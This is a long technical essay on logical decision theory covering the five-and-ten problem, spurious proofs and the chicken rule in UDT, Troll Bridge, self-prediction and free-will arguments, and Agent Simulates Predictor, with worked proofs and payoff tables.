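| Payoff checked first for taking $5 | Payoff checked first for taking $10 | The agent takes |
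|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0 | $5 |
| $0 | $0 | $10 |
| $5 | $10 | $10 |

The top row is the case of sentence S. In the middle row, the agent can't complete the argument for taking $5 because it can't prove that it won't record $0 for that act too, in which case the tie would go to the $10. So a programmer's seemingly minor choice of where to start each list can cost the agent half its money.

### A valid proof from a bad source

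Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that valid but misleading proofs, called spurious proofs, are a problem for UDT. Slepnev wrote a program to demonstrate the problem in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). His agent receives a proof as advice. If the proof is valid and establishes that some act is the best available, the agent performs that act. Otherwise it works on the problem by itself. The payoff is 5 if the agent returns 1 and 10 if it returns anything else.

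A proof can't be long enough to contain a statement about what the agent does when it receives that same proof. Slepnev avoids this problem with a program Q that produces the advice. Let X be the statement "if the agent returns 1 on Q's advice, it gets 5, and if it returns anything else, it gets at most 5". Q searches through all proofs and gives the agent the first proof of X it finds. If X is provable, Q finds a proof, the agent checks it and returns 1, and X is true. By Löb's theorem, X is provable, so the agent follows the advice and gets 5.

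Checking that a proof is valid therefore doesn't protect the agent. Slepnev concludes that a UDT agent can't rely on just any source of correct mathematics, because correct mathematics can lead it to arbitrary acts. Q is malicious by design, but he thinks a programmer could build something like it by accident. Suppose the world runs a long computation before it yields the 10. A proof that the 10 is really available has to follow that computation, while the spurious proof can ignore it and stay short. Starting the search with the acts likely to have short proofs sounds sensible, but it may find the spurious proof first. If the long computation ends in 0 instead of 10, the agent returns 1 for the same bad reason and happens to be right.

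The example leaves open how an agent could recognize a spurious proof. By the ordinary rules of logic there is nothing wrong with it.

### The chicken rule

Nesov proposed preventing such proofs instead of recognizing them. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether it can prove that it won't perform some act. If it can, it performs that act at once. Theorists call this "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule.

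An agent that follows the rule can't prove what it will do unless its axioms are inconsistent. Take an agent with the acts C and D that begins by searching all proofs up to some length:

1. Suppose there is a proof of A() = C, with room to spare below the length limit.
2. C and D are different acts, so a slightly longer proof, still within the limit, establishes A() ≠ D.
3. The search therefore finds at least one proof that rules out an act. Let X be the act that the first such proof rules out.
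4. By the chicken rule, the agent returns X.
5. The search was a finite computation, and the axioms are strong enough to verify any finite computation step by step. So they prove A() = X.
6. They also prove A() ≠ X, by the proof that the search found. The axioms are inconsistent.

So if the axioms are consistent, step 1 was wrong, and no such proof exists within the limit. The same reasoning rules out a proof of A() = D.

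This removes the collapse that began the section. If the agent could prove A() = CooperateBot(), it could combine that with CooperateBot() = C to prove its own output. A consistent agent that plays chicken therefore can't prove that its output equals that of any program whose output it has already worked out, provided the proofs are short enough for its search to cover. It can still prove A() = Twin(), as long as it hasn't worked out what its twin returns.

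Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, combines the rule with a halting oracle. His agent works in three steps:

1. If the axioms prove that the agent doesn't return some act, return that act.
2. For each act, find a payoff that the axioms prove to follow from it. If some act has no such payoff, give up.
3. Return the act with the highest payoff.

In Newcomb's problem, the world's code alone is enough to prove that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000. If the axioms also proved a different payoff, for example that taking one box pays $42, the two results for one box would together prove that the agent doesn't take one box, because the world returns only one payoff. Step 1 would then make the agent take one box, and the axioms would have proved a falsehood. So if the axioms prove only truths, the agent finds only these two payoffs, $1,000,000 for one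 box and $1,000 for both, and takes one box.

Slepnev first wrote that such a silly proof would make the axioms inconsistent. A reader corrected him, and the post now says "unsound", meaning that the axioms prove something false. They can be unsound but still consistent because the agent uses an oracle. When the oracle reports that a statement has no proof, the report can't be proved from the axioms, so the agent's action may not be provable from them either. The agent's output then contradicts a theorem, but the axioms don't prove the contradiction.

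The oracle also removes the need for an arbitrary limit on proof length. Slepnev's 2010 agent searched proofs up to a maximum length, and nothing in the world program determines what that maximum should be. A search with no limit that stops at the first answer runs into the five-and-ten problem. With the oracle and the chicken rule, the agent always returns the act that its axioms prove to be best, if there is one. Slepnev regards this as a notion of optimality that makes sense even in a deterministic world.

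The result carries over to the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, but not much further. In the discussion, he called games between different algorithms moderately difficult, since the known solutions worked only by favoring one outcome from the start. For players with different payoffs, he had "no foothold at all". Another participant had hoped the rule would yield a general way to construct counterfactual worlds, but came to find it less interesting because one could get much the same effect by replacing every occurrence of the agent with an equivalent program that the axioms can't analyze. But anyone who can find every occurrence already knows what depends on the agent, which is the problem to be solved.

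Benson-Tilsen has other concerns about the rule. It seems to make the agent undermine its own self-knowledge, and nobody knows whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its code. But he also proves that his class of agents needs something like it. Suppose that every list of payoffs starts with the best possible one. If the agent could prove that it won't perform some act, it could prove that the act has the best possible payoff, and it would choose that act or another that looked equally good. Either choice would contradict something it had proved. Given only the acts and the possible payoffs, starting with the best payoff is the only search order that guarantees the best result in every such world.

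Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm starts from the best outcome, so it has this protection when it evaluates its own acts. It lacks this protection when it evaluates the program that always returns Low. That program's output doesn't depend on proofs about it, so nothing prevents a proof that it won't return Med.

### Acts with probability zero

An agent that works with probabilities meets the same difficulty as a division by zero. To evaluate defection, an EDT agent needs the probability of each payoff given that she defects:

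P(payoff is u | I defect) = P(payoff is u and I defect) / P(I defect)

If she is certain that she will cooperate, the numerator and denominator on the right are both zero, so the fraction is undefined. Probability theory then allows no conclusion about the act she rejected, whereas logic allowed her to derive any conclusion about it.

The closest counterpart of the chicken rule is to perform any act that has probability zero. Benson-Tilsen warns that, in a framework Paul Christiano and others developed for probabilities of logical statements, this rule may only raise the act's probability to an infinitesimal, which is above zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number.

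A simpler remedy is to act at random occasionally. If an agent flips a coin between its two acts in 1% of cases, neither act has a probability below 0.5%, so every probability conditional on an act is defined. The direct cost can be small. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent would take the $5 once in 200 games and lose an average of 2.5 cents per game.

The larger problem is that the resulting probabilities may be the wrong ones to base the decision on. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take an inferior act and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. If it takes the best act, it has been damaged and would pay to be reset. Suppose the acts are taking $5 and taking $10, and the reset costs $8. The agent then values the $10 at only $2 and keeps taking the $5. The $2 is correct as a conditional expectation, because the agent needs repair whenever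 it takes the $10, but an undamaged agent that took the $10 would have no repairs to pay for.

Random acts also interfere with cooperation between twins. Suppose both players in the twin dilemma normally defect and know it, and each independently does the opposite in 1% of games. If one cooperates, she can conclude that her own random draw was unusual, but she learns nothing about her twin's. She expects $10,000 from cooperating and $11,000 from defecting. If both normally cooperate, the figures are $990,000 and $991,000. Defection again looks better by $1,000, because the players already know their normal output and only their independent random draws are uncertain.

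A reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested giving the agent a small chance of acting at random. Slepnev objected that the copies would need correlated random variables, which is not very realistic in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players used the same random draw, cooperation by one would mean cooperation by the other, and the comparison would be between $1,000,000 and $1,000.

### Troll Bridge

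Another way to deal with spurious conditionals is to compare proof lengths. A reader of Slepnev's 2011 post proposed calling "if P, then Q" silly when the shortest proof of not-P, or of Q, is shorter than the shortest proof of the conditional. Slepnev replied that one could tamper with the formal system to make the wrong proofs long, and that nobody knew how to reason about such details in general.

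*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a counterexample to a related conjecture by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant. The example was later named Troll Bridge and given a story in which an agent can cross a bridge or take a longer way round. A troll under the bridge destroys it if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as faulty logic. In the mathematical form, crossing pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the long way pays 5. The agent crosses if Peano arithmetic proves "if I cross, I get 10", and otherwise takes the long way.

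Nearly all mathematicians believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so it seems that an agent who crossed would get 10. But Peano arithmetic proves the opposite:

1. Suppose the agent crosses.
2. By its code, Peano arithmetic proves "if the agent crosses, it gets 10".
3. Peano arithmetic can verify that this proof exists, and from the agent's code it can conclude that the agent crosses.
4. So Peano arithmetic proves that the agent crosses and gets 10. By the world's code, this happens only if Peano arithmetic is consistent, so Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency.
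5. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system of this kind can do that.
6. So Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, the troll destroys the bridge, and the agent gets 0.

Discharging the assumption in step 1 gives the theorem "if the agent crosses, it gets 0". The agent finds no proof that crossing gets it 10, so it goes around and gets 5.

The chicken rule would not have helped. In the five-and-ten problem, the bad conditional rests on a proof that the agent won't take the $10, but here it is proved without any proof of the agent's output. Peano arithmetic can't prove that this agent won't cross, because it would have to prove that a certain statement has no proof. An inconsistent system proves everything, so proving that would also amount to Peano arithmetic proving its own consistency.

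The decision not to cross is defensible, because an agent that needs a proof of safety before it crosses can't get one when its safety depends on its own consistency. The conditional is odd, though, because it seems to imply that the agent would make arithmetic inconsistent by walking over a bridge. *A Counterexample* argues that people should trust their intuition that this is not a real consequence of crossing.

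One can also defend the conditional by arguing that if an agent that crosses only on proof does cross, it must have proved something no consistent agent can prove, so its crossing is a sign that something is wrong with it. But this defense treats crossing like smoking in the lesion problem, and it gets the order of reasoning backwards. To judge whether a sacrifice is sound, a chess player has to work out what follows from it on the board. If she assumes that only a player who had lost her mind would make it, she will expect to play the rest of the game badly, and will reject good moves because she wasn't already going to make them.

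The agent's decision goes wrong with probabilities as well. Suppose the agent gives probability 1 to whatever its axioms prove. Under its chicken rule, it crosses if it gives crossing probability zero, and goes round if it gives going round probability zero. Otherwise it picks the act with the higher expected payoff, and goes round in a tie. The troll now destroys the bridge exactly when the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

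1. Suppose it is provable that crossing pays 0.
2. The agent then expects 0 from crossing, if that expectation is defined at all, and 5 from going round.
3. So if it crosses anyway, only the chicken rule can have made it cross.
4. The troll therefore destroys the bridge, and crossing pays 0.
5. So if it is provable that crossing pays 0, crossing pays 0. By Löb's theorem, it is provable.

The agent is certain that the bridge would fall if it crossed, so it goes round without weighing a small risk against a gain. It would still go round even if it thought its axioms were almost certainly consistent, and even if a fallen bridge left it with 4.99 instead of 0. Yet the troll would have let it cross if it had judged crossing to be the better act.

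Acting at random doesn't solve the problem either if the troll also destroys the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random. By the same argument, an agent that expects crossing to be bad crosses only at random or by the chicken rule, and in those cases its expectation is correct. An agent that learns from experience might cross safely for years, find the proof one day, and never choose to cross again.

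A theorist can give up the chicken rule, but the five-and-ten problem then returns, in worlds much more ordinary than one with a troll that inspects motives. Troll Bridge may also be an unreasonably hard test that a good theory could fail. Demski was more hopeful in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), where he wrote that he had felt for about a year that the problem of counterfactuals, including logical ones, was "mostly settled", though he had not yet worked out a detailed theory and some of the mathematics might still fail.

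## Why agents seldom know their choice beforehand

An agent that proves its own output too early can go on to prove anything about the acts it rejects. If this happened often, it would be a serious problem for theories that reason from such proofs. In *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012), Nesov suggests that an agent normally can't predict its own decision, but adds that nobody knows how to set up an agent that provably can't.

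The agent's ignorance of its choice can only be temporary. If a program halts, one can prove what it returns by writing down every step of its run, so an agent that searched through proofs forever would eventually find a proof of its own output. Nesov hopes the agent chooses before finding that proof. Several arguments from the theory of computation support him, but each rules out less than it seems to.

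### A program that runs itself

A program that runs its own code to the end to find out what it will return, and only then chooses, never finishes. Suppose program A does this and finishes in n steps. The inner run would also take n steps, because it is the same program with the same information. A would then need at least one more step to read the result, so n would be at least n + 1, which is impossible.

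A time limit lets A finish but doesn't give it the answer. Suppose A needs 1,000 steps in all and spends 900 of them running a copy of itself. The copy also needs 1,000 steps, so A has to stop it 100 steps before it finishes. A higher limit doesn't help, because the copy's limit rises with A's. This is why the Simulator in *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* can't evaluate the agent's own code, however many steps it gets.

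Agents that simulate each other also have trouble knowing their choice beforehand. A commenter on *Anthropic reasoning by CDT in Newcomb's problem* points out that an agent who simulates Omega will never stop if Omega is simulating the agent. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* imagines Alice and Bob, who reason alike and can each predict the other. Suppose each decides to cooperate if the other will defect, and to defect if the other will cooperate. Since they reason alike, they must make the same move. But if both cooperate, each has wrongly predicted that the other would defect, and if both defect, each has wrongly predicted cooperation.

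The regress affects only programs that learn their output by running themselves. A proof of what a program will return can be much shorter than the program's run. If a program does a billion steps of arithmetic, ignores the result and returns 1, anyone who reads its last line can see what it will return.

When FairBot plays against an exact copy of itself, it proves its own output in advance, because its proof that the copy will cooperate is also a proof about its own move. This does no harm, since FairBot doesn't compare payoffs.

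### A program that does the opposite

Nesov takes the technique that ruled out a general checker for functional equivalence and applies it to prediction. Alan Turing's proof about the halting problem showed that no program can determine, for every program, whether it halts. Nesov retells this proof as a story about an agent that runs its predictor and does the opposite of what the predictor forecasts.

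Defying a forecast takes no intelligence. A box with a red light and a green light could do it, if someone wired it to flash red on receiving the forecast "green" and green on receiving the forecast "red". No forecast the box receives will come true. But an observer who knows how the box works and has seen it receive the forecast "green" can safely write "red" in a sealed envelope, because the box reacts only to forecasts it receives.

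Whether an announced forecast can be correct therefore depends on how the recipient responds to it:

| Program | Returns if told "1" | Returns if told "2" | Forecasts that come true when announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns 1 | 1 | 1 | "1" |
| Does as forecast | 1 | 2 | "1" and "2" |
| Does the opposite | 2 | 1 | none |

A predictor that announces only what it can prove won't be wrong about the contrary program, but Nesov points out that it may make no prediction. An agent can also do the opposite of an unannounced forecast, but only if it has enough computing power to work out what the forecast is.

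An agent that treats its own proofs this way follows the chicken rule. The contrary program therefore shows how an agent can keep itself from knowing its choice, but not that agents without such a rule are ignorant of theirs.

### Lloyd's result

A forecast of a decision is useful to the agent only if it arrives before the decision. In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) argues that no general forecasting method can always be that fast. He models "deciders" as programs that answer yes-or-no questions, and numbers both the deciders and the questions. Without a time limit, the halting problem implies that no program can forecast every decider. Lloyd therefore gives each decider a time limit and counts a failure to answer in time as "no".

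With a limit, forecasting becomes possible, since one can simply run the decider until its time is up. Lloyd shows that no method can do this for every decider within the decider's own time limit:

1. Suppose that some method f is always fast enough. Write f(d, k) for its forecast of decider d's answer to question k.
2. Define a new decider, g. On question k, it works out f(k, k), which is decider k's answer to question k, and gives the opposite answer.
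3. Apart from the small cost of reversing the answer, g takes no longer than f. So g also meets the time limit and has a number on the list of deciders.
4. Ask g the question that has g's own number. By its definition, g answers the opposite of f(g, g). But f(g, g) is supposed to be g's answer to this question. So f can't exist.

g disagrees with decider 1 on question 1, with decider 2 on question 2, and so on, so it can't be on the list. The forecast can still be computed if it is allowed more time. Lloyd cites a result that g can be computed in time proportional to the square of the limit, so for a limit of 1,000 steps it would take on the order of a million steps.

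Lloyd concludes that "it is more efficient to be oneself than to simulate oneself", and he thinks this explains why people feel free even if their decisions are completely determined. *Free agency and determinism* (2021) discusses the result as part of a search for a computational definition of being the source of one's acts.

But the proof shows only that any general method of forecasting decisions must sometimes be slower than the decider, not that any particular decision is hard to forecast. Lloyd's own lunch orders, for example, were easy to forecast. For years he and his wife ate at Josie's in Santa Fe, where he would study the menu for a long time and then always order the half plate of chile rellenos. Until he ordered, he felt that anything was possible. His wife knew all along what he would have, and her forecast took far less work than his decision.

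Lloyd goes too far in his test for whether someone is likely to believe in their own free will. Its last question is "Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?", and he thinks that anyone who reasons by rules, can model themselves, and answers yes is lying. He is right if the question is about all of one's decisions, but someone can truthfully answer yes about a single decision, such as what to have for lunch.

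Whatever an agent works out before choosing is part of how she chooses. If forecasting her choice takes as long as making it, the forecast comes too late. If she has a quicker method that weighs the same reasons and she trusts it, she can use that method to decide instead. *On decision-prediction fixed points* similarly suggests that modeling oneself well enough is, in the limit, equivalent to making a decision.

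But the quicker method need not involve weighing any reasons. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) distinguishes the question whether you will lose from the question whether to lose. Someone who answers the second forms an intention, based on what she counts for or against losing. Both answers give her a view of her future. Lloyd's wife used his record to answer the first kind of question about his lunch while he was still working on the second, and he could have used it too.

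### Forecasts that the agent need not accept

Lloyd presents his proof as a precise version of an idea from the brain scientist Donald MacKay, who published *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* in 1960. MacKay argues that even a perfect forecast of an agent's choice can be correct for an observer without being something the agent must accept. Suppose an observer examines her brain and correctly calculates that she will order tea. The calculation describes her brain before she hears the forecast. If she came to believe the forecast, her brain would change, and the calculation would no longer describe it.

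The observer could try to allow for the effect of her belief, and might find a forecast that would be correct if she believed it. But its correctness depends on her believing it, so she would be right either to accept it or to reject it. In the extreme case of the program that does as forecast, a forecast of "1" would come true if the program accepted it, but so would a forecast of "2".

MacKay's argument has less force when the agent's belief makes no difference to what she does. The first program in the table returns 1 for every input. Similarly, if a woman dislikes coffee, hearing that she will order tea changes something in her brain but not her order. The observer's full description of her brain is then out of date, but she would be wrong to reject the forecast of her choice.

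### Whether she can even assign a probability

Some philosophers go further and deny that a deliberating agent can give her own acts any probability, even 60%. Wolfgang Spohn defended this view, known by the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction", in 1977, and Levi defends it against Wlodek Rabinowicz in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. On this view, other people can still assign probabilities to what the agent will do, and so can she before she starts to deliberate.

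One of their arguments, which Rabinowicz (2002) examines in *Does Practical deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, assumes that a person's probabilities show in her willingness to bet. Someone who thinks rain 70% likely will pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. Now suppose that a diner would rather have red wine than white, and that the difference is worth $2 to her. Someone offers her bets on her ordering white:

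| She pays | She gets back if she orders white | Price as a share of the prize | Net gain | She |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $4 | 25% | $3 | accepts and orders white |
| $10 | $11 | 91% | $1 | declines |
| $100 | $103 | 97% | $3 | accepts and orders white |

She accepts the bets with the lowest and highest shares and declines the one in between. She looks only at the net gain, because she can make sure of winning. If the bets revealed a probability, she would accept every bet below some share and decline every bet above it.

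Hájek replies in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* that bets are a poor measure of belief when they affect the outcome being bet on. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but the chance to win a million dollars by doing so would keep him awake. That doesn't mean he had no opinion about his sleep before the bet. His reply is convincing, since the diner's table shows what she would do if she were paid to drink white wine, not what she expects to do without payment.

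Levi also argues that if a rational agent is certain she will choose rationally, only the rational options are serious possibilities for her, so the rules of rational choice have nothing left to rule out. To avoid this, he denies that she has probabilities for her own acts.

Hájek doubts that rational agents must be so sure of their rationality. More importantly, he points out that an agent can be certain that she will choose rationally without yet knowing which option is rational, so she deliberates to find out. An ideally rational agent who saw the answer at once would not need to deliberate, and Hájek jokes that the slogan should therefore be "rationality crowds out deliberation". The deliberating agent's uncertainty is again logical, like that of the observer who hasn't yet multiplied 123 by 456.

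Spohn also argues that probabilities for acts are useless, because the agent chooses the act she likes best, however probable it is. Hájek answers that some theories do use them. Evidential decision theory usually divides by the probability of the act. Brian Skyrms describes deliberation as a series of changes in these probabilities. The agent starts undecided, works out the expected utility of each option, raises the probability of those that look better than her current mix of options, and repeats this until one option has a probability of almost 1.

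Banning probabilities for one's own choices would also affect beliefs about other people. Hájek notes that if he believes his twin will choose as he does, he can't have a probability for his twin's choice without having one for his own. This also holds when the match is imperfect. Suppose an agent thinks that AlienDT will match her with probability 0.9 whichever act she chooses, and that it will cooperate with probability 0.74. She must then think that she will cooperate with probability 0.8, because 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If she isn't allowed to assign a probability to her own choice, she can't assign one to AlienDT's either, though any onlooker may.

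The philosopher James Joyce also rejects the ban, but he accepts one of the concerns behind it. In a passage quoted in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), he agrees that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should". He argues that agents can avoid the fallacy simply by keeping an act's probability out of the calculation of any act's expected utility, as causal decision theory already does.

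*Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* argues that much of the dispute is about words. Joyce holds that a deliberating agent who regards herself as free need not fit her beliefs about her own acts to her prior evidence. The paper takes this to be Levi and Spohn's view in other terms. Vavova, in a comment on Hájek, describes the disputed view as a ban on taking predictions into account while deliberating, which is weaker than a ban on having them. Huw Price has suggested a position of this kind, on which the agent may have probabilities for her own acts but they don't guide her decision.

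Even the weaker ban seems too strict for people who know their own faults. White (2020), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, argues that imperfect agents have to manage themselves, so they need to consider how they are likely to go wrong. A man who expects to drink too much at a party should leave his car at home, but he would be making an excuse if he told himself that he was bound to drink anyway and might as well start early.

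On balance, Hájek and Joyce have the stronger argument about probability. But a probability of 0.8 doesn't cause the problems that a proof does, because it leaves both acts possible and the agent can still ask what would follow from each.

### Being predictable without knowing one's choice

*Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* offers a real bet to show that a person's choice can be predictable even when she doesn't know it beforehand. In each of 100 rounds, the player pays $10 and has half a second to press one of two keys. A simple program has already used her earlier presses to guess which key she will press, and has put $20.50 on the other one.

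If she thinks each key equally likely to have the money, she expects to gain 25 cents a round, or $25 in all. She breaks even if the program guesses right about 51.2% of the time. If it is right 70% of the time, she loses an average of $3.85 a round, or $385 in all. She can be confident of this before the game starts without knowing which key she will press in round 40.

The player is allowed to read the program's code beforehand. If she could also run it in half a second, she would know its guess, press the other key and win every round. Her extra computing power would make her unpredictable to the program, which is what she wants in this game, although in Newcomb's problem she wants to be predictable.

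### When the choice is easy or someone announces it

Some choices are so easy that the agent knows what she will choose as soon as she sees the options. In Hájek's example, a restaurant offers a shot of petrol along with the wine, and the diner is certain, or nearly certain, that she won't drink the petrol. This certainty does a person no harm, because she can still tell what petrol would do to her. A proof-searching agent may have more trouble with an easy choice than with a hard one, as the five-and-ten problem showed, because the proof that it won't take the worse option can be very short.

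Habits usually let an agent predict a choice with high probability, but not certainty. Lloyd could have expected from a hundred earlier lunches that he would order the chile rellenos, but those lunches couldn't prove it. Hájek ends his paper "highly confident, but not certain" that he will reward himself with red wine.

A trusted announcement comes closer to giving certainty. Suppose that Omega never lies and tells the agent, before she chooses in Newcomb's problem, how many boxes she will take. What she hears depends on how she would respond:

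- If she takes one box whatever Omega says, Omega can say only "one box". She gets $1,000,000 and learns nothing that affects her choice.
- If she does whatever Omega says, either announcement would be true. Omega, not her reasons, determines whether she gets $1,000,000 or $1,000.
- If she always does the opposite, Omega has to keep quiet.

The second disposition is the dangerous one because the forecast depends on her choice, her choice depends on the forecast, and nothing else settles either. Gaifman's *Self reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* (1999) proposes a principle to exclude such circles by limiting what an agent may predict about her own choices. The principle is modeled on the restrictions that Bertrand Russell and others adopted against the logical paradoxes.

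Once she accepts the announcement as certain, she faces the same problem as an agent that has proved its own output, unless her decision theory lets her evaluate an act she knows she won't perform. CDT does, and so does FDT if she already has a graph of what depends on her decision function.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

An agent can also learn its own choice by simulating a weaker predictor. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is accurate but has much less computing power, so the agent can run the predictor's program before choosing. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, which draws on Gary Drescher's statement of the problem, describes it as one where more computing power seems to hurt. A() denotes the agent's output and P() the predictor's, with 1 for one box and 2 for both.

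First suppose the agent runs the predictor without knowing it is accurate. If the agent found P() = 1, it would conclude the opaque box was full and take both boxes for $1,001,000. If it found P() = 2, it would take both for $1,000. It takes both boxes either way, so an accurate predictor returns 2 and leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

Now suppose that the agent also knows that the predictor matches it, and that it finds P() = 1:

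1. The predictor matches the agent, so A() = P().
2. The agent has run the predictor and found that P() = 1.
3. So A() = 1. The agent knows its choice before making it.
4. By step 2, the opaque box is full. So if A() = 2, the agent gets $1,001,000.
5. By step 1, if A() = 2, then P() = 2 and the box is empty. So if A() = 2, the agent gets $1,000.

Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other only if A() = 2, which step 3 rules out, so both conditionals are true. If the agent acts on step 5, it takes one box, gets $1,000,000, and has proved nothing false. If it acts on step 4, it takes both boxes, and step 3 was false because either the predictor didn't match the agent or it didn't return 1. An accurate predictor therefore returns 2 for an agent that acts on step 4.

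The best course is to establish the match and choose before finding out what the predictor returned:

| What the agent has established | What it infers about taking both boxes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only that A() = P() | The box will be empty | It takes one box and gets $1,000,000 |
| Only what P() returns | It pays $1,000 more than one box | It takes both and gets $1,000 |
| Both | Anything | It depends on which conditional the agent uses |

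*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* proves results for two formal versions, in which one player uses Peano arithmetic and the other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC is the stronger system and can prove that Peano arithmetic proves only true statements. In both versions, the agent searches for proofs starting with the best payoff and working down, as Soares and Fallenstein's agent does.

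In the first version, the predictor searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic and fills the box if it finds one that the agent takes one box. The agent searches ZFC proofs up to some length. A short ZFC proof shows that the agent takes one box if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that it does, so the agent can prove that its choice matches the prediction without knowing the prediction. It then proves that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and takes one box. Because the agent's search is finite, Peano arithmetic can prove what the agent does, so the predictor finds the proof and fills the box.

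The second version swaps the systems, so the predictor searches ZFC proofs up to some length and the agent searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic. Because the predictor's run is finite, the agent can prove whether the box is full. But it can't prove in Peano arithmetic that ZFC is trustworthy, so it has no reason to expect the prediction to match its choice. It takes both boxes whatever the predictor does. The predictor can prove this in ZFC, so it leaves the box empty.

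One commenter says the agent may be right to take both boxes here, since it doesn't know that the predictor's axioms are consistent. But the commenter still worries that the agent can prove that taking only one box yields nothing and can't prove that it yields $1,000,000.

Nesov suggests a way for a strong agent to avoid outthinking a weak predictor. The predictor tries to prove that the agent takes one box, and otherwise predicts two. The agent first searches for a limited number of steps for a proof that the predictor predicts one box, and takes both boxes if it finds one. By the reasoning behind the chicken rule, it won't find such a proof in that time. The agent then looks for a quick proof that taking one box would lead the predictor to predict one box. If it finds one, it chooses at once, and its short deliberation may be simple enough for the predictor to follow.

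Wei Dai objected that the agent can always find out what the predictor returns by running it. Nesov replied that the agent chooses before it has taken enough steps to do that. Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to protect from its own predictions. Nesov had no complete answer, but he suggested that an agent might try to keep as many events as possible unpredictable in themselves but predictable given its own choice. He thought this was a good candidate for what it means to control an event. He left open the problem of proving that the agent and the predictor would both settle on one box.

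*Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* also relies on timing. Its predictor has nearly the same code as the agent but less computing power. If the Executive starts with small budgets and raises them gradually, the Correlator should prove A() = P() before the Simulator finishes running P(). This is plausible when the programs are so similar, but if the predictor uses a different method, running it might take less computation than proving that its output equals the agent's.

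Agents are seldom certain of their choice beforehand, mainly when it depends on reasoning that they haven't yet done and can't shortcut. They can still often know what they will probably choose, as people do when they predict their own behavior well. For agents that search for proofs, how often they can be certain also depends on the other programs around them. A powerful agent among weaker programs that model it could often work out its own choice from their choices, unless it decides before it has computed everything it can.
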